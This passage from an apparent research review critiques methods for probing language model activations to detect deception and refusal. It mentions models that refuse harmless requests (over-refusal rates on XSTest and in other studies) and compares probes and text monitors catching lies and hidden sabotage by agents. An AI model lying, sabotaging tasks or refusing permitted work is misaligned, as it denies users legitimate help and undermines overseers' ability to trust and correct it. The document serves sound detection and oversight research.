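Kumar tested the linear probe on harder data by asking the models to answer in eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a five-year-old. On the 27B model, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485, no better than guessing. Kumar then added responses in four of the styles to the training data, and the new probe averaged 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the drop.

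The choice of layer may have mattered more. For the second experiment Kumar also retrained the ordinary probe, still without any styled responses, and this time it averaged 0.92 on the eight styles. The first experiment used layer 27 and the second used layer 34. Of the total improvement, more than 0.4 therefore came with the new layer, while the extra training data added 0.06 on the unseen styles. (Something else may have changed too, since the ordinary probe's average on the 4B model also rose between the experiments, from 0.76 to 0.91, and Kumar reports no change of layer there.)

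Both layers give almost perfect scores on plain responses, so no validation set of plain responses could have shown which layer or which MLP settings to use. Two MLPs that both score 0.999 on plain responses could differ greatly on pirate speech, and so could an MLP and a linear probe. Kumar did not test the MLP on the eight styles, where the comparison would have been much more informative.

### One component is not one direction

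Kumar also rejects the hypothesis that a single direction represents deception, based on probes that used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Probes that used only the first component scored 0.61 to 0.80, depending on the model. Those that used five scored 0.91 to 0.99, and those that used 50 scored 0.994 to 0.999.

However, the ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction. Kumar defines the single-direction hypothesis by the same weighted sum that a linear probe computes, and that probe reaches at least 0.998. Even the 50-component probe uses only one direction, because a weighted sum of components is also a weighted sum of the original coordinates. Adding components only widens the set of possible directions.

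The test does show that the direction with the most variance isn't the best one for detecting deception. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to deception, while another averages +1 for deceptive responses and −1 for honest ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first principal component is essentially the first coordinate, so a probe that uses only that component does no better than chance. A linear probe on both coordinates is almost perfect, and the second coordinate alone is enough.

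The number of components, k, is better understood as a form of regularization. In a least-squares probe, an L2 penalty of strength λ multiplies the weights along a component with variance s by s/(s + λ), so it shrinks the low-variance directions most. Keeping k components instead leaves the weights along the first k unchanged and sets the rest to zero. This can help a lot when the number of labels is close to the number of coordinates, as on the 1B model, which has 1,200 labels and 1,152 coordinates. For that model, the formula from the constructed case multiplies an unpenalized least-squares probe's t by √(1 − 1,152/1,200) = 0.20. With 50 components the factor is 0.98, if those components contain the signal.

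The restriction is even more drastic for an MLP. With 256 hidden units and 50 inputs, it has 13,313 parameters, about a hundredth as many as it has on the full activations of the 27B model. A fair comparison would therefore tune k separately for each probe. Low values of k would also bring both probes' scores below near-perfect. With three components, the linear probe scores between 0.82 and 0.96, which leaves some room for an MLP on the same components to do better, but Kumar's MLP used the full activations.

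### The wider evidence against a universal direction

Kumar has better evidence that deception has no single universal direction. Besides the factual questions, there is a dataset of roleplayed deception and one of answers that contradict the model's own beliefs, the latter drawn from a benchmark called MASK. Linear probes scored at least 0.98 on the dataset they were trained on, but between 0.15 and 0.87 on the others. Retraining them at the layer that suits the other dataset didn't help on the 12B or the 27B model. (Kumar gives average transfer scores of 0.71 and 0.60 for these models before retraining, while the separately listed scores average 0.58 and 0.42. Transfer is poor on either set of figures.)

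A direction learned from one kind of deception therefore often fails on another. Kumar makes the stronger claim that no universal probe is possible, but testing this would require training a probe on all three datasets together. With thousands of dimensions, a single linear probe could combine a separate cue for each dataset, as long as each cue adds little to the score on the other two.

Some transfer scores suggest that a mixture of the datasets could be hard for a linear probe. On the 27B model, the probe trained on factual questions scores 0.147 on the MASK data, so it ranks most pairs backwards. If a feature indicates deception in one dataset and honesty in another, the label is the product of that feature and the type of dataset. This is the product problem from the constructed case, which an MLP can solve and a linear probe can't. A linear probe might still find other features that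 don't reverse. Kumar trained separate probes for the three datasets, so linear and MLP probes still need to be compared on a mixture.

Kumar's second argument is much weaker. Kumar subtracts honest activations from deceptive ones, finds the principal components of these differences, and compares their variance with the variance found after randomly flipping the signs of the differences. No component's variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the flipped data, so Kumar concludes that deception forms no statistically significant linear subspace.

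If the flips apply to whole difference vectors, as the description suggests, the test's result was almost inevitable. Standard PCA first subtracts the average vector. In the real data, this average is the difference between the class means, so subtracting it removes the signal the test is meant to detect. In the flipped data, the average is close to zero, so the signal remains. (Without the subtraction, flipping would change nothing, because a vector and its negative contribute equally to the variance.) The flipped data should therefore have at least about as much variance along the leading component as the real data, and all eight ratios that Kumar reports are at or below 1.

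### Two answers to one question

The honest and deceptive answers to a question share a topic and often many words. A grouped split keeps both in the same set. Kumar describes the splits as stratified by label, which balances the classes but doesn't keep pairs together, and the test-set counts suggest that some pairs were separated. On the 4B model, 241 of the 400 test responses belong to successful lies and 159 to failed ones. These proportions match the rates for the whole dataset, which suggests that an honest answer is counted with its deceptive partner. If so, intact pairs would make both counts even, but they are odd, as are the 27B model's counts of 247 and 153. An appendix lists splits of 600, 200 and 200, as if Kumar had divided the 1,000 questions, but that wouldn't produce odd counts. If the split was random, about 60% of the test responses had their partner in the training set.

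This leak should lower the scores rather than inflate them, because the partner has the other label. Suppose each activation is q + yμ + noise, where y is the label and q is whatever the two answers share. If the partner of a test response with label y is in a training set of n examples, it adds −yq/n to the weights of the difference-of-means probe. This pushes the test response toward the wrong class by |q|²/n, compared with a signal of |μ|². With n = 1,200, the push is less than a tenth of the signal unless |q|² is more than 120 times |μ|². An MLP that memorized individual questions would suffer more. Separated pairs therefore don't explain Kumar's near-perfect scores, but on a harder dataset they could make an MLP look worse than it is.

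Leaks between examples with the same label do inflate scores, and they often come from tokens. Many deception probes train on every token of a response, and neighbouring tokens have similar activations. If there are m related examples in a group, with the same label and a correlation of ρ between them, then n examples are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For instance, 400 responses with 15 tokens each give 6,000 activations, but at ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 750. A study that reports 6,000 examples may seem to have plenty of data for an MLP when it doesn't. Pairs with opposite labels are worth more than independent examples if both are in the training set, about n/(1 − ρ), because subtracting one from the other cancels what they share.

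The right way to group examples for the train-test split depends on what the probe has to generalize to. Splitting by question tests it on new questions. But if every response was written under one of the same two system prompts, the probe can learn from only one contrast between prompts, however many questions the dataset has. Testing it on other instructions to lie requires leaving some of those instructions out of the training set.

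### One statement under two instructions

The choice of instructions especially affects a popular kind of deception probe, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the same factual statement appears once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, and a linear classifier learns to tell which instruction preceded it. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

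Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. These scores are more impressive than Kumar's because the test cases, such as concealed insider trading, were very different from the training statements. An MLP could improve on them by at most 0.04.

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. With the default instructions, its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince the user of something, but only 0.374 on a set of MASK questions in which the model is under pressure to deny known facts. Replacing the default instructions with ones about giving convenient answers raised the MASK score to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the layer for 2.7%. Natarajan and colleagues also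 tuned the L2 penalty but didn't include it as a factor in this analysis.

They then trained linear probes directly on 80% of each test dataset and scored them on the rest. Nine of the ten reached at least 0.993. As with Checkervarty's instruction probes, suitable training data therefore lets a linear probe recover nearly all of the missing performance. The near-perfect scores leave no room for comparison, and some of the test sets are tiny. The smallest dataset has 54 responses, so its test set has about 11. If five are in one class and six in the other, they form 30 pairs, and barring ties the highest possible score below 1 is 29/30, or 0.967.

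Searching over instructions can also create a gap between probes if only one benefits from the search. Natarajan and colleagues report an average of 0.797 when they pick the best instructions for each dataset using its test scores, and 0.721 when they use validation data to pick one set of instructions for all datasets. The first figure includes some luck. When they split the datasets in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other only 45% of the time. If a researcher searched over instructions for an MLP but used the default instructions for the linear probe, the MLP could lead by 0.1 even if its hidden layer added nothing.

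### Harder tests and stricter false-alarm rates

Probes that score about the same on easy data can differ on harder data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four designs scored at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. On hidden sabotage by Kimi K3, the MLP scored 0.05 higher than the linear probe, and two designs that combine many tokens and layers scored 0.98, which was 0.04 higher than the MLP.

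But a test can also be too hard. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a logistic regression and a quadratic classifier on 1,000 examples of lies in conversation, using the same learning rate and number of epochs, then tested both on four other kinds of lie. The table shows AUROCs at about two-thirds of each model's depth. For the "own data" columns, they trained a logistic regression on half of each test dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

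| Type of lie | Mistral 24B: logistic | Quadratic | Own data | Gemma-2-27B: logistic | Quadratic | Own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Hiding the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers to harmful questions | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Denying harmful knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

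The gap between the two classifiers ranges from −0.18 to +0.19, and most of it isn't evidence of how the models store deception. The quadratic classifier's largest lead is on Gemma's denials of harmful knowledge, where it scores 0.54 and the logistic regression scores 0.35. But the logistic regression ranks most pairs backwards, and reversing its ranking would give 0.65, so it separates the classes better than the quadratic classifier does. Both were trained on a different kind of lie from the one tested here, and small differences in what they learned can move a score above or below 0.5.

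The own-data columns for Gemma-2-27B look more promising, because linear probes trained on the right kind of lie score between 0.61 and 0.92, above chance but below the ceiling. A tuned MLP trained on the same halves could show whether the rest of the signal is nonlinear, but Moustafa and colleagues trained only the logistic regression this way.

Comparing probes at a low false-alarm rate can reveal differences that AUROC hides. Suppose three probes each have an AUROC of 0.95 and produce normally distributed scores. The scores of honest responses have a standard deviation of 1 for every probe, while those of deceptive responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2. If only 1% of honest responses may trigger an alarm, the probes catch 17%, 50% and 75% of deceptive responses, respectively. An MLP can change the spread of the scores as well as their averages, so it could match a linear probe's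 AUROC and still catch far more or far fewer deceptive responses.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a large difference of this kind between a probe and a text monitor, a second language model that reads what the agent does. On Qwen3.5-397B, at a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the monitor did. The two were closer in AUROC.

Probes with near-perfect AUROCs can still differ in how many lies they catch at a low false-alarm rate. If both classes have normally distributed scores with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 catches 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate and 84% at a 0.1% rate, while a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 catches 98% and 90%. Kumar's test set is too small to measure this difference. It has 200 honest responses, so a 1% rate allows two false alarms and a 0.1% rate allows none. Even with 10,000 honest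 responses, a 0.1% rate would allow only ten.

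## Refusal probes: small test sets and few matched comparisons

A refusal probe uses a language model's activations to predict whether the model will decline a request. Researchers disagree about whether models store refusal linearly, but they have rarely tested this by comparing a linear probe with an MLP. Many of the available test sets are also too small to reveal a modest gap between the two.

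### Three labels under one name

Studies of refusal use at least three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the model refuses it, and whether a refusal is mistaken (often called over-refusal). Harmfulness depends only on the request, while over-refusal also depends on the response.

Harmfulness and refusal may be easiest to read at different token positions. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the end of the fixed template text that follows it cluster by whether the model refuses. A probe trained to predict refusal from the last token of the instruction may therefore mostly detect harmfulness.

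Whether an MLP has any advantage can also depend on the label. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and another is +1 if the model is about to refuse and −1 if it is about to answer. A linear probe can find mistaken refusals by subtracting the first coordinate from the second, because the result is highest for harmless requests that the model refuses. But if the label is whether the model responds appropriately, it equals the product of the two coordinates, and only an MLP can solve this because it is the product problem again.

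*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used test set for mistaken refusals. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The table shows how often four setups from 2023 refused the safe prompts. The last column gives the expected number of full refusals if a researcher sets aside 20% of the prompts for testing.

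| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals | Full refusals in a 20% test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 95 | 54 | 19 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 35 | 39 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |

These rates are little evidence about current models, but they show that the number of positive examples depends on the model as well as the test set. It also depends on how the researcher treats partial refusals, in which the model objects and then answers anyway. If they count as refusals, the first row has 149 positives instead of 95. Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, 13 concern private details of fictional characters, so a probe for an open model with a similar refusal pattern could score well just by recognizing fictional characters.

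### Why harmful-versus-harmless contrasts are too easy

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) study how emotional language makes models refuse harmless requests. They drew 512 requests from four test suites, including XSTest, and used half to train a logistic regression at each layer to separate refusals from answers, then picked the layer with the highest AUROC. When the other half were presented without emotional language, Llama-3.1-8B refused all the harmful requests and 17% of the harmless ones.

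With behaviour like this, a probe can predict refusal quite well without detecting anything about the model's decision. Suppose 128 of the 256 held-out requests are harmful and 128 are harmless. The model refuses all 128 harmful ones and 22 harmless ones, and answers the other 106. A probe that reads only harmfulness ranks the harmful refusals above every answered request, and ties on the harmless refusals. Its AUROC is

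128/150 + ½ × 22/150 = 0.93

If a linear probe and an MLP both scored 0.93, both might be detecting harmfulness rather than refusal. A probe that detected only harmfulness would score 0.5 on the harmless requests alone.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) trains linear probes on two narrower contrasts. Probes that separate refusals of harmless requests from refusals of harmful ones are perfectly accurate from the early layers on, which suggests that they rely on obvious differences between the requests. As with the near-perfect deception probes, this leaves no room for an MLP to do better. Probes that separate harmless requests the model refuses from harmless requests it answers become more accurate through the middle layers. This contrast is more useful for comparing probes because they can't separate the requests by harmfulness.

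Röttger and colleagues wrote each unsafe prompt as a small edit of a safe one, for example by changing the thing to kill from a Python process to a person. This makes vocabulary a weaker cue to harmfulness, but related prompts must then stay on the same side of a train-test split. Of the safe prompts, 150 have their own unsafe counterpart and the other 100 share 50 between them, so the 450 prompts form only 200 independent groups.

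### One direction, several directions or a curved shape

In the best-known linear account of refusal, from 2024, researchers computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They used 512 of each and found that 32 of each also worked well. They had no regularization penalty to tune, but they selected the best layer and position on validation data. Changing activations along the resulting direction changed whether the model refused, in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

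This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal, but it doesn't show that the direction is the best way to detect refusal, or that an MLP would do no better. For deception and high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio found that the difference of means was better at steering the model, even though logistic regression was the better detector. The best layer for steering could also be well before the best layer for detection.

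Later work complicates the idea of a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* finds several independent directions that influence refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that different directions mainly change how a model refuses, not whether it does. A linear probe can add up evidence from many directions, so neither result implies that a probe has to be nonlinear.

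Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that refusal is inherently nonlinear. They ran six small models on everyday instructions from one dataset and harmful instructions from another, but do not state how many they took from each. They labeled the instructions by dataset, not by the models' responses, so they measured the separation of harmful from harmless requests.

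They reduced the activations to a few dimensions with PCA, which is linear, and with t-SNE and UMAP, two nonlinear methods that try to keep neighbouring points together. They then measured how well the two classes clustered, using a score called the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV). To compute it, one standardizes each of the D coordinates, halves it, and takes

GDV = (average distance within a class − average distance between classes) / √D

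A score of 0 means the classes overlap completely, and −1 means very strong separation. The best PCA scores for the six models ranged from −0.40 to −0.51, and the best UMAP scores from −0.65 to −0.89. Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude from this difference that refusal has a nonlinear structure.

The GDV improves when clusters are more compact, though, and a linear probe doesn't need compact clusters. Suppose one coordinate is exactly +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and a second is a standard normal variable unrelated to harm. A linear probe separates the classes perfectly. The average distance is 0.56 within a class and 1.20 between classes, so the GDV is (0.56 − 1.20)/√2 = −0.45, in the middle of the PCA range. UMAP tends to pull neighbouring points into tight clumps, which improves the GDV even when the classes were already linearly separable.

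PCA is also a poor substitute for a linear probe because, as in Kumar's study, the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that best separate the classes. Hildebrandt and colleagues trained neither linear nor MLP probes, so their results don't rule out a representational gap of zero.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and refused 147. Kazei trained linear probes to distinguish the refusals from the wrong answers, using the activation just before the model's first word.

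Kazei standardized the activations, reduced them to 16 principal components and fitted a logistic regression with scikit-learn's default penalty setting, C = 1. Kazei scored the probes by five-fold cross-validation at 29 layers, and the headline result is from the best layer. In an appendix, the number of components ranges from 4 to 64.

Unusually, Kazei compares each probe with classifiers that use only features of the question, such as its words, length and topic. The probe beat the best of these by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the lead was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between folds. Kazei warns that leads this small are biased upward, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers, while the text classifiers' score is the best from only four designs. All of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its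 training data ended, so Kazei also trained a probe on those questions alone.

These data would suit a comparison with an MLP because the linear probe's AUROC of 0.944 on Qwen3-1.7B leaves some room for improvement, and the text classifiers would show how much of an MLP's score comes from the question itself. But none of these refusal studies compares a linear probe with an MLP trained under equal conditions.

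### What 90 test prompts can show

Suppose someone runs the missing comparison on XSTest. A 20% test set has 90 prompts, and the standard error of an accuracy of 0.90 is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 90) = 0.032

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.84 to 0.96, and a true MLP accuracy of 0.93 would fall well inside it. The prompts are also related to one another, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

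As in the medical study, comparing the two probes on the same prompts is more informative than comparing their separate intervals. For AUROC, a researcher can use the paired bootstrap. For accuracy, the standard method is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that exactly one probe gets right. Let b be the number that only the MLP gets right and c the number that only the linear probe gets right. The MLP's accuracy minus the linear probe's is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of test prompts. If the probes are equally accurate, each of the b + c prompts is equally likely to favour either one.

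With few such prompts, we can compute the probability directly. If the MLP wins five and the linear probe wins two, the two-sided p-value is 0.45, because seven coin tosses often split at least that unevenly. With more prompts, we can use

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and call the difference significant at the 5% level if χ² exceeds 3.84.

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. Suppose the MLP is three points more accurate and exactly one probe is right on 7% of prompts, so that the MLP alone is right on 5% and the linear probe alone on 2%. If g is the advantage and d is the share of prompts on which exactly one probe is right, the number of test prompts needed for 80% power is about

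n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With g = 0.03 and d = 0.07,

n = (1.96 × 0.2646 + 0.84 × 0.2629)² / 0.0009 ≈ 610

With 610 test prompts, we would expect b to be about 30 and c about 12, which gives χ² = 7.7. If the test set is 20% of the data, the full dataset must have about 3,050 prompts, nearly seven times as many as XSTest.

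With only 90 prompts, the exact version of McNemar's test would detect the three-point advantage about 8% of the time, so a researcher who found no significant difference would learn almost nothing about whether an MLP helps. Testing on all 450 prompts through cross-validation would raise the power to about 67% if the prompts were independent. With Kazei's 549 refusals and wrong answers, the power would be about 76%. Both figures are somewhat too high, because probes from different folds share most of their training data.

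The number of prompts needed depends on both the accuracy gap, g, and the share of prompts that exactly one probe gets right, d. Detecting a three-point gap takes about 1,310 prompts if d is 15% instead of 7%. Detecting a one-point gap with d at 7% takes about 5,500. Testing the probes on separate sets of prompts would be wasteful, since each set would need about 1,350 prompts to detect a rise in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.93.

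Mistaken refusals are harder still because they are rare. Qwen3-8B refused 6.25% of the harmless requests in Miao and colleagues' study, so even 256 harmless requests would yield only 16 refusals. With 16 refusals and 240 non-refusals, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for 128 of each.

### Estimating the sample size from a pilot study

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to plan such comparisons. A researcher first runs both probes on a small pilot dataset and records the difference in their scores, then looks for a training set large enough that each probe's score should be within half that difference of the best it could achieve. If both scores are that close, the probes' order can't reverse.

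To find that size, they use a standard bound from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's accuracy falls short of the best possible by no more than

√(2 log(2F/δ) / n)

where n is the number of training examples and F is the number of different classifiers the method could produce. For a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates and δ = 10⁻⁸, they calculate that a bound of 0.05 requires about 40,000 examples.

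That figure seems to rest on an undercount. Zhu and colleagues treat each weight as a 32-bit number with 2³² possible values, and set F to 2³² times the number of weights. If the weights can vary independently, F should be 2³² raised to the power of the number of weights, and the same bound then gives about 73 million examples. The undercount also makes the data requirements of the different probes look much closer together than they should, because the corrected requirement grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. Worst-case bounds like this one are usually far higher than the amount of data a probe needs in practice, so the recommended sizes are at best a rule of thumb.

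The experiments are more useful, because they include a direct comparison between logistic regression and an MLP with 20 hidden units. Both probes read activations from BERT, and Zhu and colleagues searched the same five learning rates and four batch sizes for each, with early stopping. They ran each comparison with five random seeds and used McNemar's test to estimate its power. (They print χ² with proportions in place of counts, so anyone who uses their formula has to multiply the result by the number of test examples.)

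The MLP was more accurate than the linear probe at predicting which of six length ranges a sentence belonged to, but the comparison did not reach sufficient statistical power until there were 3,072 test examples and 12,288 training examples. On the task of detecting whether two words in a sentence had changed places, the comparison still lacked power with 16,384 test examples. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this comparison "collapses", meaning that the two probes can't be told apart.

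That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the accuracies. At the largest size, the probes' accuracies differed by 0.013 on average. If they differed by that much in every run, and exactly one probe was right on 10% of the examples, χ² would be 16,384 × 0.013² / 0.10 = 28, far above 3.84. A few poor training runs may account for most of the average difference, or the power estimate may be low because it comes from repeatedly sampling only part of the test data. In either case, the result doesn't show that the probes are equally accurate.

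Small pilots also make the recommended sizes unstable. Zhu and colleagues average the absolute difference in accuracy between the probes, which would be above zero by chance even if the probes were equally good. With 64 test examples, two equally good probes would differ by about 0.02 on average if exactly one of them were right on 5% of the examples. Zhu and colleagues observed a difference of 0.022 at that size. For the swapped-word task, the recommended training set ranged from 800,000 to 7.8 million examples, depending on the size of the pilot.

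A pilot can instead estimate the share of prompts on which exactly one probe is right. A researcher can then put that share into the power formula, along with the smallest advantage that would matter. But 90 prompts give only a rough estimate of this share too. If the observed share is 7%, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 12%, and detecting a three-point advantage could take from 260 to 1,040 test prompts.
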